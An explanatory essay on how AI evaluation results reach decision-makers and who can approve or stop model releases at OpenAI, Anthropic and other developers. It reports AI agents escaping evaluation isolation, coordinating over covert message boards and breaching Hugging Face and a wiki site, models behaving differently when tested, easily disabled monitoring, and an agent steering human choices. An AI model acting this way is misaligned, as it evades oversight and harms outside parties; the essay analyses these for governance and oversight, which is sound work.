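# Who reads AI evaluation results and who can stop a release

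## Why a test result does not settle whether to release a model

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) test their models before releasing them. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Evaluations produce scores, transcripts, expert judgements and written reports. People with defined authority then decide whether to release the model, and they have to weigh these findings against the benefits of release and the risk they are prepared to accept, so the results alone do not settle the decision.

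Much of the testing concerns severe harm. In the May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. The company looks for such risks in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over the model itself.

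A capability threshold is a predefined level of ability at which a company says a model needs stronger protections. OpenAI expresses its thresholds as tiers. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the second of three tiers when it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 could. The protections, called safeguards, include filters that block dangerous answers, limits on access, monitoring of use, and security against theft. Residual risk is the risk that remains with these safeguards in place. Safety engineers in older industries assign it to a "risk owner", who decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe, applies this idea to AI.

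A release can take several forms. In an internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model, often well before anyone else. In a limited release, the developer gives access to selected customers, researchers or security specialists. Google did this with its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, and is withholding it from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A general release opens the model to the public, usually through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to a model running on the developer's computers). In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download.

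A developer that hosts its own model can later tighten the filters, suspend an abusive account or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall published weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore recommends considering intermediate steps before releasing weights. It cites the open-weight model GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners evaluated in controlled settings before broader access and an API followed. The full weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete.

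The same findings can support one form of release and count against another. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on two separate decisions. The company paused the general release of new models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough. It also limited its own employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

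A test result does not settle whether to release a model, because tests are incomplete, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and someone needs the power to act on that decision.

### What the tests leave out

OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, through better prompting, added tools, or software that lets it work through long tasks. A model that completes half the steps of a simulated network intrusion in the laboratory may get further when a patient attacker uses it.

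Tests also measure only proxies for the dangerous abilities that thresholds describe. A developer cannot let novices try to build a biological weapon, so it tests the model on related tasks, such as laboratory troubleshooting questions, and decides in advance what score would suggest that a threshold is near. OpenAI acknowledges that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score does not establish that it has. The company then adds attacks by human experts, consultations and outside evaluations, and makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

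These statements are slightly in tension, because if a test gives only a lower bound, a low score can rule out a dangerous ability only on some assumption about how much more others could extract. OpenAI uses a safety margin to deal with this, and has at times treated a model as over a threshold merely because it could not rule this out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, multiple developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A more cautious company might have withheld its model because of the same uncertainty.

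The decision to release a model depends on more than its abilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how safeguards against AI disasters might fail, separates ability from propensity, the tendency to use an ability harmfully. Showing that a model can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt it. Propensity is harder to test than ability because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A model may therefore behave well in an evaluation because it recognises that it is being tested.

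A sound test of an open-weight model can still miss risks that its release creates, because users can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) and so remove its safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that some techniques make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, but that researchers have undone this by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. They argue that developers should assess the most dangerous version a well-resourced group could make from the weights, and should report wider uncertainty about residual risk than for a model behind an API.

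One proposed remedy is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer must spell out the steps from its test results to its conclusion. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that safety cases suit mature technologies and cannot rule out unknown risks, so relying on them may create a false sense of safety. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

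### How much risk is acceptable

Better tests would reduce the uncertainty about a model, but someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept. OpenAI says it does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. Its framework defines severe harm by the number of deaths or the dollar value of the damage, but gives no acceptable probability for such harm. Other policies are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such documents, criticises one developer for promising to continue "in a safe manner" without defining the phrase precisely. In US aviation, by contrast, Ziosi and colleagues note that the Federal Aviation Administration, not the airlines or aircraft makers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

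A simple calculation shows why the choice matters. Suppose that a company can either release a model or hold it back, and that holding it back counts as zero. If all goes well, release brings a benefit B. If it leads to serious harm, it brings a loss L. Call the probability of serious harm, with safeguards in place, p. The average value of releasing the model is then

(1 − p) × B − p × L

and this is positive only if

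p < B / (B + L).

If the benefit B is 1, a decider who thinks the harm would be 99 times as large will release the model only if the probability of harm, p, is below 1/100, or 1%. Another, who thinks the harm would be 9 times as large, has a limit of 1/10, or 10%. If an evaluation puts p at 4% and both accept the figure, the release is worth 0.96 − 3.96 = −3 to the first decider, who withholds the model, and 0.96 − 0.36 = +0.6 to the second, who releases it. Both are honest and have read the result correctly, but they disagree about the size of the loss relative to the benefit, which the evaluation did not measure.

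Further testing might not help, because narrowing the estimate to between 3% and 5% would change neither decision. Both would release if a safeguard brought p down to 0.5%, and both would refuse if testing showed it was 12%.

A limited release might also lead the deciders to agree, though less reliably than it seems. Suppose restricting access cuts p from 4% to 0.8%, below the cautious decider's limit of 1%. If the restriction also halves the benefit, that limit falls to 0.5/99.5, or about 0.5%, and the cautious decider still opposes release.

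The formula leaves out any harm done by holding a model back, for instance if people defending computer networks have to do without it. If this harm is C, the limit becomes (B + C)/(B + L). In the example, any C above 3 would reverse the cautious decider's choice. But a limit that looks strict for one model may be loose for a series of them. Ten releases that each have an independent 1% chance of causing serious harm have about a 9.6% chance of causing it at least once. A decider who regards some losses as unrecoverable may also reject the averaging and insist on a lower limit.

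Real evaluations do not produce a figure as clear as 4%, either. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to get closer to one. For each route to harm, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They also scale the result by the form of release, with public API access set at 1, restricted access below it, and open weights possibly above it. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate of $500 billion in annual damage worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Many of their other inputs are illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they find the evidence too thin to support a number. They write that the cyber calculation "does not determine release decisions".

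The decision also depends on who bears L. In the cautious case, the total loss is 99. Suppose the company would bear 9 of it in lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its name, other people would bear the remaining 90, and the company would collect the whole benefit. The company's limit is then 10% if it counts only its own gains and losses, and 1% if it counts everyone's. At p = 4%, the company expects to gain 0.6 and everyone else expects to lose 3.6, so a company could follow the rule exactly and still release a model that leaves the world as a whole worse off. A company could also be too cautious if it ignored benefits that users and researchers may receive but that it never gets paid for.

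Internal testing has already harmed an outside company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their cyber risks fully.

*agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), warns that a deployer could pick a loss value (L) or a margin that favours approval. It proposes declaring the values and the decision rule before reading the results. This prevents anyone from adjusting the values to fit a finding, though the values may still be wrong.

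### Who has the power to act

Even if the tests were good and everyone agreed on the limit, someone would still have to stop the release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes two kinds of control. Technical control concerns whether people can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that the system should be stopped. Institutional control depends on technical control, but having the technical means to stop a system does not guarantee that anyone is in a position to use them.

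According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised network traffic in the Hugging Face incident in May 2026, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI's *Control Room* later described a system that halts model output within 35 seconds "of a decision to intervene". A faster switch would have made little difference during the two months before anybody understood the traffic.

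To be informed in this sense, the person deciding on a release must understand the data the company has. A senior manager may approve a model based on a technical team's assurance without being able to judge that assurance. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes questions to put to such a manager. One is how the decision would change if the technical team had not adequately understood a risk that the manager accepted on trust.

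Authority means being able to stop the release, not just recommend a delay or publish a concern. For independence, Rosenbacke and colleagues want the challenge to come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through. Time matters most when a decision is irreversible. A company that finds a fault in a hosted model can still restrict it, although it cannot undo harm that has already occurred. With open weights, the power to stop a release is useful only before publication.

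Who holds these powers in practice depends on each company's approval chain, and outsiders know some parts of that chain much better than others. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies have become more open about their external releases in recent years. Outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment, although companies often use their most advanced systems internally first.

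## How findings reach the people who decide

The people who approve a release cannot read everything their company's tests produce, so they depend on what others select, summarise and pass on. A finding usually begins in a transcript, the full record of what a model wrote and did in one run of a test. Evaluators, the staff who run the tests, turn many transcripts into scores and explain them in a written assessment. Colleagues criticise the assessment, executives approve it, the board receives a copy, and the company may publish a version with some passages removed. A finding can be left out or weakened at any of these steps, even if everyone involved is honest.

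### From transcripts to a written report

Suppose evaluators run a model through 1,000 simulated office tasks, and in three of them it switches off the log that records its actions. The evaluators could accurately report that the model left the log on in 99.7% of runs. If one of them read 50 transcripts chosen at random, they would have about a 14% chance of seeing any of the three. An automated search for log tampering might find all three, but only if somebody had thought to run one. The score is mostly enough for a reader interested in average reliability, but someone deciding whether to let the model work on the company's own servers would want to know about the three runs and read what the model wrote just before it switched off the log.

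Good scores can also discourage people from looking further. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on a report Anthropic published in August, highlights a case where the measures of progress looked good and nobody opened the underlying notebook for three days.

Anthropic brings such evidence together mainly in its Risk Report. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. The company's own specialists assess the risks and write the draft. For each way a catastrophe might happen, they describe what the models can do, how they tend to behave, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains.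 They also explain whether they think the benefits justify that risk.

Because of this schedule, not every release comes with a Risk Report. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In the next Risk Report, the company reviews how it decided to deploy such internal models and whether those decisions still look reasonable. Staff may therefore use a model for some time before the fullest account of its risks exists.

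Report writers also have to compare their evidence with a capability threshold, and their headline depends on how the company has worded that threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to cause harm, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, a change Anthropic made to match the threat it was most concerned about. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that its models may significantly help people trying to cause harm but do not meet the new threshold. An executive who heard only that the models were below the threshold would not learn that they may give this help.

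Short summaries of overall risk can also omit important qualifications. In an April 2026 report on its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", and added that it would need to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low. Someone who passed on only "very low" would be quoting the report correctly, but would leave out the increase in risk and the need for faster progress on safeguards.

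OpenAI ties its documents more closely to particular models. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, staff compile their test results into a Capabilities Report. This goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as an internal group of safety leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. In a separate Safeguards Report, staff list the ways a planned deployment could lead to severe harm, match each to the safeguards against it, and assess the remaining risk. Anthropic introduced a similar pair of reports in October 2024 and moved to Risk Reports when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

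With two reports, confidence in the safeguards is less likely to influence the judgement of what the model can do. The advantage of a single Risk Report is that its authors have to consider all the company's relevant models together and give an overall assessment, which matters because models that each look acceptable might look less acceptable as a group.

### Criticism, circulation and redaction

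Before executives see a Risk Report, Anthropic asks the authors' colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. It usually consults trusted outsiders too. The authors may then revise the draft, but the internal feedback still goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two approve the report, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, along with their decisions and the feedback. Including the feedback lets everyone who receives the report see objections that the revised version might not mention.

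The procedure does not require the authors to answer each criticism or record which ones led to changes. The board and the trust also normally receive the criticism after the executives have decided. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn about a related failure, in which a company adds a real objection to the record only after the event, so the record proves that somebody heard the objection but not that it could have changed anything.

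Anthropic tried a version of this process in 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published their assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, with a signed review by two colleagues, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and another by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They finished the main draft on August 20, sent it to the reviewers, and made further edits, partly in response to the reviews, before publishing the report on October 28 (Anthropic, 2025).

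Such edits can make criticism hard to follow, because the criticized passage may no longer exist. METR faced this problem when it reviewed the section on automated research and development in the February 2026 Risk Report. It published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) recommends reading the original review, which covers the text as METR first received it. For the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also had access to a draft of Anthropic's internal review, five passages missing from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

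An approver who receives all this material still has to read it. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The February report ran to more than 100 pages, and Anthropic put an executive summary at the front. The policy ensures that approvers receive the details and the objections, but it cannot ensure that they read past the summary, and the people who write the report decide what the summary includes.

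Staff below the executives don't all read the same version of the report. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share the unredacted report with all employees who had regular security clearance. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic promises the unredacted report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted one to the rest of the staff with regular clearance. Anthropic explains that some information may matter to the risk assessment but be so sensitive that it calls for "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grows.

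This concern is reasonable, since each additional reader of a passage on how to evade the company's monitoring might leak it. But under the same policy, Anthropic relies on employees who have read the full report to raise concerns if the public version leaves out something essential. Two hundred readers are enough to make a quiet omission difficult, but the policy does not specify which teams they should come from, and they will be a shrinking share of staff as the company grows. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in the public version and to try to give a brief reason for each, but makes no such promise about the version for ordinary staff.

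OpenAI's 2025 framework gives employees less information. They may ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, but the company can limit what it tells them about highly sensitive matters.

Anthropic may remove text from the public version of a Risk Report to meet legal obligations, protect trade secrets, prevent misuse or preserve privacy. It removed a whole appendix from the February 2026 report. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring of its AI agents can be disabled in simple ways, but it gives the details only in the unredacted version. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic wanted to keep those details out of search engines and future models' training data. The blog describes this as reasonable but still a notable gap in transparency.

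Readers can see from a marked redaction that something is missing, but they have no such clue about a problem that the authors left out or never heard about. The blogger thezvi found the August report moderately reassuring, but only assuming that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

### The warnings OpenAI did not act on

Problems can be left out of reports because nobody has recognised their importance. This happened at OpenAI in the weeks before the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Staff saw signs of trouble several times, but the right people did not hear about them in a way that made their importance clear.

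OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May, a team at the company saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed cases of unauthorised internet access. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research environment. The staff who responded traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and recognised that the agents were using a shared software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

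The service broke down on July 4 under the volume of agent activity. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses, and the evaluations resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the message board existed, or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Yet a team had seen message-board activity in May, and responders had identified a board only eight days earlier.

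This gap helps explain why the repair was not enough. The responders rebuilt the compromised server, which happened to erase the message board but did not change the agents' tendency to cooperate through channels they were not supposed to use. By July 8 the agents had set up another board, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its data. On July 19, another security alert prompted an investigation, which connected the two events a day later, almost eight weeks after the first sighting. In OpenAI's account, this was an emergency investigation rather than a scheduled check, though Rosenbacke and colleagues call it a July audit.

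This was difficult partly because the behaviour did not clearly belong to any one team. OpenAI notes that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents, and that recognising them may take specialists from several teams. A security specialist would naturally ask how the agents got in and how to keep them out, while a researcher who studies model behaviour might have asked why agents meant to work alone were helping one another, and whether they would do it again.

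OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says its current system would have caught the relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been useful, but the sighting in May came more than six weeks before the breach, and the June alert two weeks before. Another alert would have changed little if the person who received it had again decided that the evaluation could continue.

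OpenAI's new rules on what people must do after an alert may matter more than the monitoring. In June, the evaluation continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also setting out which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The pause rule will help only if the monitors or the staff class the alert as severe, which nobody did with the activity they saw in May.

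Outsiders know much more about how the agents behaved than about how the warnings were passed on within OpenAI. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. But their work did not cover the events in training that preceded the attack, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, so OpenAI's account remains the main source on the failure to escalate. In it, OpenAI identifies the people who noticed the activity in May only as "an internal team" and does not say whom they told.

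Axios covered the early warning signs in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) when OpenAI published its account on August 26. Less than two weeks later, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had failed to disclose a similar incident, in which a group of its agents had taken over an outside website to use as a message board. Even a detailed public report on one incident can leave readers with an incomplete idea of how often similar incidents happen.

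### When AI systems filter the evidence

METR's investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to examine, so they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. AI companies have the same problem on a much larger scale, because they use tens of thousands of agents internally and no human team could read all the records.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026) is a report for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It examines how far companies have gone with "handoff", the gradual transfer of AI research and development to AI agents, including checking the work and eventually deciding what to do with it. AI systems already produce some of the data and environments for testing models, and they summarise, filter and analyse the results.

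At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week. Other automated steps filter out false alarms and summarise the rest, and researchers then review about 50 transcripts, or about one in every 2,000 flagged.

Pistillo and colleagues also estimate how much of all agent activity people review. Anthropic does not publish its total number of transcripts, but it reports that the monitors flag one or two in every thousand. If the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week are 0.1% to 0.2% of the total, the total is between 50 million and 100 million a week. Fifty reviews then cover between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of transcripts, or at most one in a million. For OpenAI, the researchers infer from the company's reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding runs were sent to people for review.

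These are rough estimates. The Anthropic calculation uses rounded figures from two company publications and covers only the company's most-used internal platform. It also counts only dedicated safety reviews, but employees see some of the remaining 99.9999% of the activity when they work with agents. The February 2026 Risk Report lists this informal monitoring alongside security monitoring and checks on proposed code changes.

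A low rate of human review does not show how many problems go unnoticed. Reading a few transcripts may be enough if the automated filters choose the right ones. Suppose that 40 transcripts in one week contain a serious problem and that human reviewers read 50 transcripts that week. If the monitors flag 90% of the 40, 36 remain. If the next filter passes on 75% of those, 27 reach the reviewers, along with 23 false alarms. If the reviewers recognise 80% of the real problems, they find about 22, and the company misses the other 18, nearly half, even though its monitors flagged 90%. With perfect filters, all 40 problems would be among the 50 transcripts, and the reviewers would find 32 and miss eight.

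To find out which situation a company is in, Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the whole process by planting flaws in agents' work, such as a code change containing a hidden way into the system, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration similarly tests its airport staff by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray screens. Apollo has already used planted flaws to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps.

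Pistillo and colleagues point out that people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test, so the test's results will probably look better than everyday performance. Testers can also plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. In June, the responders at OpenAI noticed the message board but did not understand what it meant, so a test that measured only whether they noticed it would have recorded a success.

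One proposal is to measure the time from an agent's action to an effective fix. This includes the time until a monitor flags the action, the time until a person reviews the flag, and the time until someone resolves the problem. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Most of the delay came after the review began, so faster detection would have made little difference.

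Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments watch for sudden increases in review time, since these could mean that an incident has overwhelmed the reviewers. They imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 reviews a week, the flags would take 100 weeks to review, although the researchers accept that a company could speed up in an emergency. The example also exaggerates the problem if the 5,000 are raw flags, because Anthropic's monitors already produce about 20 times that many in an ordinary week and automated filters dismiss nearly all of them. The example is more apt if the 5,000 are cases that passed the filters and need a person's judgement. A company under pressure to reduce its review times could also let AI agents close cases on their own, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report those cases separately.

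They also want companies to list the decisions they will never delegate to AI. The list might include large training runs, internal deployments, shutdowns of agents and any weakening of the company's oversight of agents. People still make the major decisions on whether to go ahead, but agents are taking on more of the work leading up to them. By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise and approve the results. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which.

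Reserving a decision for people does not ensure that they form their own view. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which researchers secretly assigned an AI agent an option to favour, and the human participants chose that option 86% of the time. If there were two equally attractive options, they would have chosen it about 50% of the time without any influence. A manager who must approve a deployment based on an AI-written summary could be in a similar position, with no obvious sign that the summary favours one answer. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose giving managers some deliberately flawed recommendations from AI agents and publishing how often they reject them. They also propose that companies disclose any case in which an agent made a decision that the company had reserved for people.

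## Who approves a release inside AI companies

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to release a model, after an internal group gives its advice. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with a second officer. Other large developers publish less about who decides, and Google DeepMind refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Who decides matters most when people disagree about the same evidence.

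### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the company's approval chain. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) still refers readers to the appendix for details of how the company governs deployment.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group first reads the Capabilities Report and concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that the company needs to investigate further. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group then reads the Safeguards Report. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and suggest stronger ones or a different form of deployment. OpenAI wants the group's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

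The group's conclusions go to "OpenAI Leadership", which the company defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk. It can reject the group's advice or decide without the group's participation. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", so its members cannot delay a launch by withholding their recommendation.

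Leadership also appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and chooses the chair, a post that OpenAI expects to rotate. If the members disagree, the chair decides for the group, so a chair could in principle recommend a release that most members oppose. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but it does not promise to record the views of members who disagreed.

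The group has some influence beyond advice. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm and which OpenAI uses to set its thresholds. It decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It can also ask for outside opinions and more expensive tests. The group therefore shapes the evidence available when leadership decides.

OpenAI has a fast track for urgent cases. If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, perhaps because staff have learned something new about a model, the company can ask the group to process a report urgently, and the chair works with leadership on an immediate response. The fast track is for dealing with new dangers, not for speeding up launches. It has no deadline, and it does not give the chair stop authority, the power to halt a deployment without anyone else's agreement.

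OpenAI's 2026 framework adds a written justification for each model it covers, explaining why the company considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that conclusion. The advisory group's recommendations inform the document. This is useful because an approver who has written those conditions down will find them harder to ignore later. But OpenAI does not specify who writes or signs the justification.

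Under the newer framework, OpenAI OpCo LLC is also legally responsible for compliance with California's law on frontier AI, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the European Union's code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees severe risks for EU purposes, although OpenAI does not say that this board approves individual releases. The advisory group and several senior officers may propose changes to the framework, but the legal department runs the process and decides which changes are necessary.

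If leadership rejects the group's advice, the group has no formal way to appeal. The board, whose Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, can reverse them. OpenAI promises to explain its reasoning in public reports on major deployments, but it does not promise to disclose whether leadership followed the group's recommendation.

### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic has no standing advisory group of this kind. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of these decisions afterwards. They must approve the Risk Report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the marginal risk argument, that a model adds little risk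 because other developers' models already pose the same risk.

Anthropic lists six duties for the officer. The most important for releases is approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions, based on the company's risk assessments. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, and checks that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, comply with it. Finally, the officer oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources, and handles reports that the company may have broken it.

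Whoever interprets the policy can affect what the company has to do. In its account of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it replaced the placeholder tasks specified for testing a model's autonomy without updating the policy. One reading of an ambiguous passage would have required that update. The company believes the new tasks were a stronger test. Under the current rules, the board must approve changes to the policy, but the officer can decide what the policy means without the board's approval.

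The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. Both probably have to consent, so either could block a release by refusing to approve the report, but Anthropic does not say so. It also provides no tie-break, deadline or referral to the board. Anthropic is more precise about redactions. If the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust judges that a public report leaves out too much, the report counts as "significantly redacted", which triggers an outside review if it covers sufficiently capable models. A similar sentence about releases would make clear that one objection is enough to block them.

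Anthropic also does not specify who appoints the officer, for how long, or who can dismiss them. If the chief executive can replace an officer who refuses to sign, a refusal may only delay the release. Under the policy, staff can report a suspected breach to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and they can take a complaint about the officer's own conduct to a member of the board. Neither rule protects an officer from the chief executive.

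The step-by-step approval procedure applies to Risk Reports, but Anthropic releases some models between reports. For these, the policy relies on the officer's general duty to approve relevant decisions. It does not define which decisions are relevant or specify what the chief executive has to sign.

Joint approval dates back to at least May 2025, when version 2.2 of the policy left the "ultimate determination" to the same two people. Anthropic kept that phrase when it rewrote the policy in February 2026 and in four later updates.

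### What other developers disclose

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, examines twelve frameworks as published by late 2025. It provides much of the information outsiders can use to compare the other companies.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three bodies that could be involved in decisions: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Version 3.0 replaced these names with the "appropriate governance function". The councils may still exist and do the same work, but readers of the newer version cannot tell which of them would review a model, or whether any of them could stop its release.

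Meta mentions a leadership team and describes how leaders from several disciplines help assess risks. It sets fairly clear criteria for when a model may go ahead. However, the SaferAI researchers found no explicit role for challenging the leaders' conclusions. Meta consults outside experts "where relevant", which lets the company decide when to consult them.

Microsoft is the only one of the twelve companies that explicitly designates risk owners, who are senior executives with delegated authority over risk. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, though its framework does not clearly define the role. The framework falls under Microsoft's ordinary corporate governance, including internal audit, which could give the company a check that younger developers lack. However, the researchers could not tell whether the auditors assess the AI risks or only check that staff followed the procedures.

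xAI's rules for deciding on a release are vague, and the company describes no structured way for risk findings to reach senior management or the board. It also weakened its commitments during 2025, often replacing "would" in the February version of its framework with "may" in the August version. For example, if a risk is serious enough, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

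G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. This board and the company's Executive Leadership Committee receive detailed results of the capability tests at least every six months. Judging by their titles, none of the board's four members runs a product or sales team, which should make it easier for them to recommend a delay. But SaferAI's researchers say only that the board "plausibly" advises and challenges management, so it is unclear who would prevail if the board and the executives disagreed.

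Some of the other companies have quite different arrangements. At the South Korean company Naver, the board of directors or its risk management committee makes the final decision. At Cohere, the chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist. Amazon sends any test result above its threshold to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president in charge of the team developing the model.

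In the table below, the entries for OpenAI and Anthropic follow those companies' own documents, and the others follow the SaferAI study.

| Company | Recommender | Approver | Power to overrule | Are names public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Board of directors | Bodies and posts, but not the group's members |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, with criticism from colleagues | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trust if the marginal risk argument plays a major role | None stated for ordinary decisions | Posts, but not the officer's name |
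| Google DeepMind | Unclear | "Appropriate governance function" | Unclear | No; version 3.0 dropped the names of three councils |
| Meta | Leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | Unclear | Little detail |
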